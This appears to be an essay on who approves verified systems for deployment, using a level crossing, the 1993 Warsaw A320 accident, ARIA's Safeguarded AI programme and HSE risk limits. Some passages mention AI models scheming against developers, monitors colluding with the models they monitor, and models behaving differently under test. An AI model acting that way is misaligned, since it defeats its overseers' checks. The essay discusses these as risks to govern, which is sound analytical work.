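# Sociotechnical Gating: Who Decides When a Verified System Is Acceptable for Deployment

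## What a deployment gate decides, and why verification does not settle it

A deployment gate is a point at which a named person or body decides whether a system may be put to a given use. Regulators run such gates for new aircraft types and medical devices, and some AI companies run them for their own most capable models. A gate is sociotechnical when the people in charge of it consider the technical evidence together with the system's users, its operators, the institutions around it and the people it could harm.

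The difficult cases are systems that engineers have already verified, that is, shown by proof, analysis or test to meet their stated specifications. Approving such a system is still more than a formality, because the specification may be wrong for the place where the system will run, and because even a system that meets a good specification leaves some risk, which falls on particular people.

### The basic terms, at a level crossing

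Suppose a controller detects trains approaching a railway level crossing. Its specification requires only that the red lights start flashing at least 25 seconds before any train reaches the road. An engineer verifies the controller by correctly proving that it meets this requirement for every permitted train speed and every sequence of sensor readings.

Validation means showing that the specification, and the system built to it, fit the real need and setting. The crossing is 12 metres wide. Someone walking at 1.2 metres per second clears it in 10 seconds, but someone with a walking frame, moving at 0.4 metres per second, needs 30. If they step out just before the lights start, they are still on the crossing when the train comes. If there is a care home beside the line, a 25-second warning is too short for this crossing. The engineer would learn that by visiting the site, not by rechecking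 the proof.

Suppose the railway changes the requirement to 40 seconds and the engineer proves that the new version meets it. Some drivers will still go through the red lights, and a longer wait may tempt more of them to try. The risk that remains after all the planned safeguards are in place is called the residual risk. Acceptance is the decision, by someone with authority, that the operator may impose this risk in return for the expected benefit. A footbridge and a road tunnel would remove most of the risk, but they would cost money, and someone has to decide whether the lives saved justify the expense. The decision is also about whose lives to protect, because the longer wait that protects slow walkers may put drivers and train passengers at more risk.

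A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For the crossing, it would contain the proof, the sensors' failure records, a survey of who walks there, the assumed train speeds, and an account of what could still go wrong. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025) values safety cases because they let others examine reasoning that would otherwise stay implicit, and ask for whom and under what conditions the assumptions hold. But judging what is "acceptably" safe requires a standard, and the engineers who write the case cannot set it by engineering alone.

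### Measuring risk and judging safety

William Lowrance's *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976) is the classic statement of that limit. It separates measuring risk, which means estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, from judging safety, which means deciding whether people should put up with that risk. Measuring risk is empirical, while judging safety depends on values and belongs to politics and personal choice. On this view, a thing is safe when people judge its risks acceptable, so nobody can measure safety. Two towns with identical crossings and accident estimates could reach opposite decisions without either miscalculating the risk.

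Building on Lowrance, Habli defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI, and calls acceptability social rather than technical. But Habli also doubts that measuring risk is purely technical, because the estimate depends on factors that are hard to quantify, such as how users will behave with a tool.

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had already named part of this problem in 1972. He used "trans-science" for questions that people can ask of science but cannot answer with it. One example was the harm done by very low doses of radiation, which would take billions of mice to measure directly. Another was the probability of an extremely rare reactor accident, since no one can run enough reactors for long enough to observe how often it happens. Both are questions of fact, on the measuring side of Lowrance's distinction,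 yet they have no experimental answer.

Testing self-driving cars raises a mild form of the same problem. If a car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car that averages one failure per million miles would still have a 37 per cent chance of a clean run, and it takes about three million clean miles to reach 95 per cent confidence. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which uses this example, adds that the inference holds only in the same operating domain, meaning the same conditions of place, users, tasks and environment. It could fail if human drivers get used to the cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. Whoever approves the car therefore accepts some risk of failure and relies on an uncertain estimate of that risk.

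### Warsaw, 1993

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died, one of the pilots and a passenger.

*Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes the conditions built into the aircraft's braking system. The ground spoilers, panels on the wing that destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway, could extend only if either both main landing gears carried enough weight to compress their shock absorbers (at least 6,300 kg each) or the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards, could open only if the shock absorbers on both sides were compressed. These conditions were meant to stop either device from opening in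 flight.

The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in wind, and had added about 20 knots to the approach speed, which Lufthansa's manual allowed. They also banked slightly to the right against a crosswind. By then the wind had shifted to an 18-knot tailwind, above the permitted 10 knots. The right landing gear touched down first, lightly, and the extra speed kept the wings generating lift.

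| Seconds after first contact | Metres from start of runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | Right landing gear touches |
| 4 | 1,113 | Crew select full reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,525 | Left landing gear touches; spoilers and reversers unlock |
| 11 | 1,680 | Spoilers fully extended |
| 14 | 1,900 | Full reverse thrust |
| 31 | 2,800 | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |

As far as the record shows, the logic behaved as specified. The investigators found the aircraft serviceable, and the spoilers and reversers unlocked when the left gear took the load. The mismatch was in how the specification defined being on the ground. For nine seconds the crew believed they had landed, but the braking logic's condition for a landing was not met, and the crew could not override the logic.

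The investigators gave the crew's decisions, not the software, as the cause, and found that the crew could still have abandoned the landing. They said the crew's actions were affected by the braking design and by an operations manual that gave no way to work out the longer landing distance at the higher speed. The accident does show a validation failure, because a condition that suited ordinary landings did not suit a fast, banked one on a wet runway with a tailwind.

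Better formal work might have caught some of this. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin rewrote the flight manual's description of the brakes in a formal notation, which helped expose ambiguities and gaps. The investigators' own account is also ambiguous. They wrote in one passage that the wheel brakes do not depend on compression of the landing gear, and in another that compression armed all three braking systems. But the main recommendation to the manufacturer, from Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, was to analyse whether crews should be able to use spoilers and reversers in an emergency regardless of the logic. An override would help a crew in the same position as the one at Warsaw, but it would also let another crew open a reverser in the air by mistake. Someone has to weigh those two dangers, and a proof that the logic meets its specification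 does not help them do that.

### VIPER, and what "proved" means

Nobody disputed that the braking system at Warsaw did what its designers had specified, but the dispute over the VIPER microprocessor was about the verification itself. By the usual account, researchers at a British Ministry of Defence laboratory designed VIPER in the 1980s for safety-critical uses, and its promoters advertised the design as mathematically proved correct. Charter Technologies, which had bought rights to market VIPER, sued the ministry in 1991, alleging that this claim was false. The company went into liquidation before any court could rule.

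The two sides meant different things by "proof". The designers had linked the top-level specification to the circuit through several intermediate descriptions, using formal proof for some links and simulation or less formal argument for others. Critics held that only a complete formal deduction should be called a proof. Avra Cohn, the Cambridge computer scientist who carried out much of the formal work, had warned that even if every link were complete, a proof could only relate one description to another, not to the physical chip.

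Computers can now check every step of a very long proof, so the completeness of proofs is much less disputed. But Cohn's point still holds. Someone deciding whether to deploy a "verified" system needs to know which description the engineers verified, against which specification, and how anyone knows that the physical device matches that description.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues take these gaps seriously in their ambitious attempt to base AI deployment on proof. They use the name Guaranteed Safe AI for a family of approaches with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee, which outsiders can audit, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

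The level crossing shows why verification needs a world model. The engineer's first proof only related sensor readings to flashing lights, but people care about whether a train hits someone. To prove anything about that, the engineer needs a model of trains, failing sensors, fog, and people on foot and in cars. The specification could then set an upper limit on the yearly probability of a collision, and the verifier would check the controller against that limit. The guarantee may be a full proof, a sound bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that approaches the right answer as computing time grows.

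Definition 3.1 of the paper sets three criteria for calling a system guaranteed safe. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee. The world model must cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible. The specification must encode "societal risk criteria", which "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation".

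Someone has to choose the limit in that last criterion, because mathematics does not supply it. A verifier can check a limit of one death in ten years as readily as one in a thousand, and the proof holds relative to whichever limit was chosen, even a bad one. Because the definition says only "ideally", a company could also write the specification alone and still obtain a valid certificate. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that technical solutions are not sufficient. They count it as a benefit of their approach that developers must state their assumptions, so that a regulator and the public can challenge any that they find socially unacceptable. This seems to me a strong point in favour of formal specifications, since the body deciding on deployment can argue about a written limit far more easily than about a developer's general assurance.

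(Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "This is a strong point in favour of formal specifications, since a body at a gate can argue about a written limit far more easily than about a developer's general assurance.")

The world model brings in a further choice. Dalrymple and colleagues give a small formula for the gap between model and world. Suppose that the specification covers *n* steps, and that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system that provably satisfies the specification in the model then satisfies it in the real world with probability at least

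(1 − ε)ⁿ

With 100 trains a day, the crossing has 36,500 train passages a year. If the model is wrong at most once in a million passages, the guarantee holds for a whole year with probability at least 96.4 per cent, and for ten years with probability at least 69 per cent. The guarantee can fail without causing a collision, so these figures are lower bounds, not accident forecasts. But the one-in-a-million figure is an estimate from outside the proof, and somebody has to decide whether to rely on it.

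### ARIA's go/no-go proposal

The £59m *Safeguarded AI* programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, included that decision in its plans. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, a lead author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper. Its founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI meant to ensure that another AI acts only within agreed limits. The gatekeeper is a technical check on a system's behaviour. A separate strand, TA1.4 (sociotechnical integration), covered the deployment gate, where people decide whether to deploy the system.

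TA1.4 was to develop processes for diverse groups of stakeholders to deliberate about acceptable risks and safety specifications, and to make go/no-go decisions about any new deployment, release or publication. They would make these decisions after seeing the safety guarantees from TA2, the machine-learning strand. Dalrymple's reason for the gate was that a method for building AI that certifiably obeys arbitrary specifications is dangerous if the specifications neglect the people affected. TA2 was also to have its own gate, a diverse board that would govern releases with the sole mission of ensuring that expected benefits substantially exceed risks.

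In revising the thesis, Dalrymple moved the sociotechnical work from TA2, which was to be a single large research effort, to TA1, where several academic groups could work in the open. ARIA (2024) offered £3.4m for two to six teams over up to 18 months, with £1m planned for a second phase. It later funded six teams to study deliberation and governance. The money paid for research into how deployment decisions might work, but it did not create a body with the power to stop a release.

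The programme then abandoned the selection of a TA2 team. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from that November, Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected and that many of the capabilities TA2 was meant to develop would probably arrive anyway. The decision left the planned board with no organisation to govern. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

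Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the second version of the thesis, moved TA2's £18m into tools for mathematical modelling and verification and made cybersecurity the first application. ARIA has since backed eight cybersecurity projects with £22m. TA1.4 remains, with questions about how to elicit and combine people's preferences, how a proof can keep its credibility when it passes between organisations, and how institutions can stay accountable. Ammann drops the go/no-go wording without giving a reason. The new thesis leaves the deployment decision to the institutions that receive verified products, such as a regulator weighing a vendor's safety case. This plan is more modest and probably more realistic for a research funder, but it depends on those institutions having gates that work.

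### Would a good enough specification make the gate redundant?

One could object that people should make this decision when they write the specification, not after a system has been verified. If the public has deliberated well and written its limits into the specification, then a system that meets it has already passed. A second approval adds delay, and it lets officials refuse a system for reasons nobody wrote down, or approve one that doesn't meet the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale whose top level encodes everything that humans might want, in all contexts, and a specification at that level would leave a deployment gate nothing to decide.

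Nobody has one. Even "harm", as the same paper points out, has edge cases where people disagree about whether anyone was harmed, and a measurable stand-in for harm can differ from actual harm once a capable system optimises for it. To allow for error, the paper proposes that designers watch a running system for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and says they could approve the system for a limited period only.

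For routine decisions, though, the objection is largely right. Once a rail authority has accepted a specification and a world model for a type of crossing, an inspector with a checklist is enough for the hundredth example, and a full hearing would be wasteful. But the authority still made an earlier decision for the whole class, which a verifier's result could not have supplied. It accepted the specification, the model along with the estimate of how often the model is wrong, and the remaining risk on behalf of everyone who uses those crossings.

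The inspector also has to judge whether the hundredth crossing belongs to the class. It may not if a care home has opened beside the line, but the proof will look the same as it did for the other ninety-nine.

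## Defining the system, the use and the assumptions to be judged

The first job at any deployment gate is to write down what class is being approved. Without that description, the inspector at the hundredth crossing can't tell whether the crossing belongs to the approved class. The description should state the version of the system, the software around it, who will use it, for what task and in which operating domain. It should also state the fallback, meaning what happens when the system fails or conditions move outside that domain.

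### Drawing the boundary

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses the example of RobotCorp, a company that wants to use an AI coding agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5. RobotCorp's safety case covers the agent as the company has configured it, together with the controls that monitor the code it writes and watch for attacks on other company systems. RobotCorp also relies on the agent as Google supplies it, the internet, its own corporate functions and the law, but these are outside the boundary of the safety case and RobotCorp does not vouch for them.

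That is honest, since RobotCorp did not build the model, but if Google changes the model, the safety case will rest on a version that is no longer in use. The description therefore needs a version number and should record how the system may change while the safety claim is in force.

Capable developers sometimes fail to define the system being judged. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its models were unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals against their developers' wishes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the case described the models and test environments but did not define a system for deployment, so it was unclear what the case was assuring. This may be because an inability argument is meant to hold in many settings. But what a model can do depends partly on its tools, and the reviewers asked for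 explicit limits on version, context and capability beyond which the case would no longer apply.

A well-scoped claim is specific enough that someone could notice when its conditions are not met. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that is safe when authorised employees use it with text-only inputs from internal sources. Anyone who sees a contractor upload a photograph can tell that the claim no longer applies. A stricter version adds that the system detects when it has left its validated range and then halts, limits what it does or hands over to a person. The handover also needs scrutiny, because it protects people only if the person taking over is paying attention and has time to act.

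### Approving a use, not a model or a brand

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue that permission should cover a deployment in a particular domain, never a model in general, mainly because AI ability is uneven across tasks that look alike. They cite a field experiment in which AI made management consultants faster and better at many tasks, but 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex managerial problem correctly. Those models are now several generations old and the weak spots have moved, but people approving a deployment cannot assume that they are gone.

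The same model might be acceptable for drafting routine letters and unacceptable for diagnosing patients without supervision, so approval should cover a specific use rather than a model. Medical device law already ties approval to a stated intended use. Approving a brand is even worse than approving a model, since a company can replace the model behind a product and keep the name. Each use also needs what Konrad and colleagues call a deployer of record, a named party who is responsible for it. With a freely downloadable model, that duty falls on whoever builds it into consequential work, though Konrad and colleagues concede that this is harder to enforce.

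The strongest reason to judge models as well as their uses is that some dangers are present wherever a model is deployed. If a model can help an amateur write malware, deployers cannot remove that danger by each carefully limiting their own use. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute reports this argument for acting when developers train and release models, although it treats many of the criticisms of model-centred governance as compelling. The argument justifies a gate at release. But public access with a given set of safeguards is itself a use that someone can describe and judge, and approving it does little to establish whether a bank should let the model refuse loans.

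### How scoping goes wrong

A scope can be too broad. "Customer support" could mean telling people a shop's opening hours or advising them whether to stop a direct debit. Good test results on opening hours will then be wrongly treated as evidence that the system can advise on direct debits.

The way people use a system can also change after it is approved. Suppose a housing office approves a chatbot to explain its application forms, and a year later 30 per cent of the questions are about whether the applicant qualifies for a home, a use nobody decided to allow. Konrad and colleagues propose tracking the share of logged queries that fall inside the declared scope, which here would have dropped to 70 per cent. The office would need someone to sort the logs, but that is a small burden compared with the harm of wrongly turning families away.

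A scope statement should list the forbidden uses that people will foreseeably try, along with the permitted ones, because forbidding a use does not prevent it. The Knight essay points to people who hold very long conversations with chatbots, which can weaken the effect of safety training. Carmakers have to allow for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles even where a contract prohibits it.

Another common mistake is to approve a component without considering the people around it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note that many disasters come from unexpected interactions between parts that each work correctly. They often attribute these interactions to a system boundary that included the mechanism and its direct users but left out the wider organisation. Jatho and colleagues, whom they cite, applied a hazard analysis that covers organisations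 to a prescription-monitoring system and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both.

Taken literally, this advice sets no limit on what to include. The Knight essay attributes the deaths after Hurricane Katrina to weakened public services and crumbling infrastructure as well as the broken levee, and no flood engineer can fit all of that within the system boundary. A workable rule is to include whatever the people deciding on deployment can require someone to change, and to record the rest as assumptions.

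### Turning a proof into a list of assumptions

A proof or a test result has the form "if these things hold, harm is at most this likely". The assumption list is the "if" part, written out in full. Each entry needs an owner who can act on it, and a sign that would tell the owner it has failed. For the level crossing with its 40-second warning, the list might begin like this:

| Assumption | Owner | Sign that it has failed |
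|---|---|---|
| No train exceeds the line's speed limit | Train operator | On-board recorders show a breach |
| The sensors detect every train | Maintenance contractor | Sensor counts differ from signalling records |
| The controller runs the software that the engineer verified | Signalling engineer | The software's digital fingerprint does not match |
| Everyone can cross in 40 seconds | Rail authority | A yearly camera survey finds people still crossing |
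| Few drivers go through the red lights | Road authority | Cameras count more than an agreed number a month |

The last two would not appear in a proof about sensor readings and lights, so an engineer who builds the list only from the proof will miss them.

Owners also need to agree in advance what counts as failure. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) quotes an objective for applicants to define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods to "guarantee that design assumptions hold". Monitoring cannot guarantee this, because it finds a failed assumption only after a delay. With a yearly survey, residents of a new care home could be at risk for most of a year. Approving a system at the gate therefore includes approving the interval between checks.

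*Embodied AI in Action* (2026) collects advice from panellists at an engineering congress that year. They recommended assigning responsibility for oversight early in a programme rather than after launch. They also wanted operating limits stated in concrete terms, such as road types, weather and speeds for a vehicle, or how close people may come to a robot.

More capable AI will not necessarily supply the list of assumptions. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) discusses the internal models that some AI systems learn in order to predict their surroundings. These differ from the explicit mathematical world models in Guaranteed Safe AI. A learned model may associate poor visibility with more collisions, but it usually contains no explicit statement that the vehicle's safety claim assumed a certain visibility, or of what follows when fog breaks that assumption.

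AI companies' own lists of assumptions are often incomplete. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 50 per cent on this point because it acknowledged that its safety cases need many assumptions but did not spell them out. The raters suggested some, including that a model's written reasoning reflects its real reasoning and that a monitoring model does not collude with the model it monitors. There is no obvious way to notice if the monitor starts colluding, but the assumption that it won't should still be listed, and the risk estimate should include the chance that it is false.

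### What a wrong model does to a small number

Let *p* be the certified probability of harm, *m* the chance that the world model behind the certificate is wrong, and *h* the probability of harm if it is wrong. Then

total risk = *p*(1 − *m*) + *hm*

Suppose *p* is 1 in 10 million, *m* is 1 in 1,000 and *h* is 1 in 100. The first term is just under 1 in 10 million and the second is 1 in 100,000, so the total is about 1 in 100,000, or about a hundred times the certified figure.

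*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes this argument about global catastrophes. It points out that the probability an expert calculates is conditional on the expert's argument being sound. In its example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million.

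In the first example, almost all the risk comes from the second term. A better proof that cut *p* to zero would still leave the total at 1 in 100,000. A fallback that works even when the model is wrong, and cuts *h* tenfold, would cut the total almost tenfold.

Nobody can measure *m* directly for a particular model, so Ord and colleagues look at how often careful people make mistakes. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals do. They also distinguish errors of theory, modelling and calculation. Computer-checked proofs have nearly eliminated calculation errors wherever people use them, but they do not prevent errors of theory or modelling. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the physics but left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their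 model, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

A safety argument can be flawed even if the system is safe. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State put the yearly chance of creating a planet-destroying form of matter below 2 in a billion. The argument had about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but anyone alive to do the analysis would have seen that the Earth had survived, however high the risk was. Their corrected estimate was lower, at under one in a trillion.

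The objection that uncertainty could lower the risk as easily as raise it holds for moderate probabilities, but a tiny *p* has almost no room to fall. A more serious difficulty is that *m* and especially *h* are guesses. If *m* were 1 in 100,000 and *h* 1 in 1,000, the certified figure in the first example would be only about 10 per cent too low. For a system certified at 1 in 1,000, the original *m* and *h* would add only about 1 per cent. The formula therefore shows that anyone offering a very small *p* must also defend an *m* and an *h*, but not that every certificate is wrong by a factor of a hundred. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to courts, and mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far smaller than any realistic chance of human error.

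If a second, independent argument has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, both arguments are wrong only once in 100,000 times, and the total in the first example falls to about 1 in 5 million. But if both arguments use the same survey of who walks over the crossing, an error in it can make both wrong, and much of the gain disappears.

### Must someone understand how the system works?

One reason to suspect a large *m* for a neural network is that nobody can explain in detail how the network reaches its outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain this from the network's internal activity. Konrad and colleagues accept their findings as useful evidence but call it a fallacy to make them the decisive condition for deployment. They argue that evidence about how a system works does not authorize anyone to use it.

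The proposal would require six things: a defined domain, outputs that someone can check independently, monitoring after release, a named accountable party, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawal. Each scores 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and 0 if not. The overall score is the lowest of the six, so excellent monitoring cannot make up for having no appeal. A system that scores 0 cannot be deployed, and a score of 1 only allows the responsible institution to consider deployment. The proposal is based on how hospitals come to trust surgeons, which depends on exams, supervision, liability and the threat of losing a licence, and requires no theory of how a surgeon's brain works.

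Bloomfield and Rushby argue the other side on engineering grounds. Critical systems may need to fail less than once in a billion demands, and showing this by testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure. Engineers have made up the difference between that and the testing they can do by understanding almost completely how a system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning and regard Guaranteed Safe AI as speculative, so they want simpler, well-understood guards around the AI. Where the guard needs AI for perception, as in a self-driving car, they accept that engineers must also place some trust in the AI.

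The risk of deception strengthens the case for looking inside a model. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares testing a model for deceit from the outside to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He calls it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant" of how very powerful systems work. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that nobody can fully establish what a model is optimising for without interpretability. Outside checks may also be getting weaker. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

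Against this, Konrad and colleagues cite a "53-point gap" between what a model represents internally and what it does. The figure comes from *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which tested a small open model on 400 short patient cases, 144 of them hazardous. The model's answers flagged 45 per cent of the hazards, while a simple classifier reading its internal activity scored 98.2 per cent at ranking hazardous cases above harmless ones. Yet the best method of adjusting that activity corrected only 19 of 79 misses and turned 4 of 65 correct answers into wrong ones.

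This evidence is weaker than it looks. The gap is a ranking score minus a detection rate, which are different measures. A physician also wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages, so a classifier that only recognised the physician's writing would get a ranking score of about 83 per cent. If the result does hold up, it also partly supports the opposing view, because a clinic could use the classifier as an alarm that sends the case to a nurse, without needing it to correct the model.

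The demand for full understanding also has problems. Amodei wrote that it made no sense yet to mandate such inspections, since nobody knew what a law should require. Orgad and colleagues concede that interpretability research has rarely influenced deployment decisions. Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that Google DeepMind's team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems, and Anthropic's team has made a similar move. Understanding would not be enough anyway, since the engineer understood the 25-second crossing controller completely and it was still wrong for people with walking frames.

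So Konrad and colleagues are right that understanding cannot replace the rest of the gate, but their surgeon analogy applies poorly to systems that may behave differently when tested. They partly concede this by accepting that internal evidence is necessary where it is the only reliable signal. *interpretability will not reliably find deceptive ai*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests using interpretability as an extra signal whose errors differ from those of outside tests, much like the second argument in the calculation above.

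The assumption list for a frontier model should therefore include "it behaves in use as it did under test". The developer should own this assumption, and internal monitoring can provide one sign that it has failed. Until such monitoring is reliable, the safer uses are those where a simple guard can keep *h* small. For example, a model could propose changes to a signalling timetable while a conventional interlock stops two trains from entering the same track.

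## Setting the level of risk that counts as acceptable

Once engineers have estimated the total risk, including the chance that their model is wrong, the people deciding on deployment need a level to compare it with. Whether a figure such as 1 in 100,000 is high or low depends on what it measures. It would fall within the range that British regulators tolerate for a bystander's yearly risk of death, but would be a hundred times too high for an airliner's hourly risk of an accident caused by its own systems.

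### Fixed limits and "as low as reasonably practicable"

The best-known general limits come from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety. They go back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The inquiry's inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, because the public had too little information to understand the basis of nuclear safety regulation. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) applies the approach to hazards in general.

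Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 as the most that any substantial group of workers should face for much of their working lives. For members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society", the limit is 1 in 10,000. Above these limits, HSE regards an activity as unacceptable whatever its benefits, apart from exceptional cases. Below 1 in a million, for workers and public alike, it calls the risk broadly acceptable and does not usually require further action to reduce it. Risks in between are tolerable, meaning that people put up with them for some benefit, and whoever creates them must keep them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

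Suppose 500 people regularly walk over the level crossing, and trains kill one of them every 40 years on average. Each user's yearly risk is 1 in 20,000. That is under the limit but fifty times the broadly acceptable level, so the railway has to look for improvements. A footbridge that lasts 80 years would save about two lives. HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million in 2001, which makes the bridge worth £2 million. If it cost £3 million, the railway would probably still have to build it under ALARP, even though the cost exceeds the benefit, because the duty ends only where the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The railway could reasonably refuse if the bridge cost £40 million.

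The £1 million corresponds to 100,000 people each paying £10 to cut their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, and is not a price on anyone's life.

Weighing cost against benefit keeps regulators from spending money on tiny risks when it would save more lives elsewhere. But on its own it doesn't limit the risk to any one person. If a few residents of the care home face ten times the average risk at the crossing, their yearly risk is 1 in 2,000. That is five times the limit for the public, but regulators would miss it if they looked only at the average over all 500 users.

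Fixed limits have faults too. HSE reports the criticism that they push regulators towards worst-case estimates, which alarm people and lead to spending out of proportion to the benefit. HSE's own limits also rarely affect decisions. In 1999–2000, for example, the death rate in British mining and quarrying was 1 in 14,564, far below the limit for workers. HSE warns against treating its figures as rigid benchmarks. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and two other safety consultants, criticises how people use such targets.

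A limit on individual risk also doesn't account for how many people are exposed. If a product gave each of a billion users a one-in-a-million risk of death per year, the risk to each user would be broadly acceptable, but the product would kill about 1,000 people a year.

### Comparison with a human or an existing system

A regulator can avoid choosing a numerical risk limit by requiring a new system to be at least as safe as whatever it replaces. This makes most sense where the existing practice is dangerous. If human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country and replacing them all with self-driving cars would halve that, then holding the cars back for five years to make them even safer would lead to about 2,500 more deaths than deploying them now.

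Choosing which human to compare the system with is harder. The average driver's record includes crashes by drunk and exhausted drivers. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2025), a survey of Australian dermatologists, 30.3 per cent wanted any AI that supports diagnosis to match the error rate of the best-performing dermatologist, a standard that nearly all dermatologists fail to meet.

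*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites experiments by Liu and colleagues in which participants would accept automated cars only if they were substantially safer than human drivers. It also cites a study by Nees in which most people rated their own driving as above average, so a car only slightly safer than the average driver would seem to them less safe than driving themselves. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions made by AI* reports that people with this eye condition gave most weight to the error rate and to a second check, and much less to whether a human or an AI decided.

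The same error rate can produce different patterns of harm. A thousand copies of one model may all miss the same kind of tumour, whereas a thousand doctors make different mistakes. People may also make more trips if a replacement system is cheaper, so total deaths can rise even if the risk per trip stays the same.

### Aviation's one in a billion

Aviation engineers work to a target of one in a billion per flight hour for each failure condition that could cause a catastrophic accident. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the number comes from. Aircraft systems accounted for about four accidents in every 10 million flight hours. The people who set the target wanted to improve on that record, so they aimed for fewer than one. They then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and shared the allowance among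 them:

10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

US law states the standard in words. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines an "extremely improbable" failure condition as one that is not expected to occur during the total operational life of all aeroplanes of a type. The FAA's guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, covers how to calculate average probabilities per flight hour.

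A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million hours. A failure condition with a probability of one in a billion per hour has about a 9 per cent chance of occurring in that time, so the number is consistent with describing the failure as not anticipated. But if all 100 conditions were exactly at the limit, the fleet would have about nine accidents. The limit of one in a billion applies to each condition separately, so the total risk of a crash per hour could be 100 times higher.

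The target depends on a past accident rate, an assumed count of failure conditions and a decision about how much safer flying should become. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that the FAA makes that decision in aviation, whereas frontier AI companies rely on their own capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no explicit risk tolerance in one company's framework.

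### Accidents that kill many people at once

Many people regard one accident that kills 500 as worse than 500 accidents that each kill one. Regulators can reflect this with an F-N curve, a graph of the highest yearly frequency (F) they will accept for accidents that kill N or more people.

HSE's criterion fixes one point on such a graph. It regards a major industrial site as intolerable if accidents that kill 50 or more people are likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk to the surrounding population just tolerable after improvements. HSE refers readers elsewhere for ways of extending the criterion to other numbers of deaths. A common way is to draw a straight line through the point on a graph with logarithmic scales:

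F(N) = (1/5,000) × (50/N)ᵃ

The exponent *a* is the slope. If the number of deaths is ten times higher, the acceptable frequency is a tenth as high with a slope of 1 and a hundredth as high with a slope of 2.

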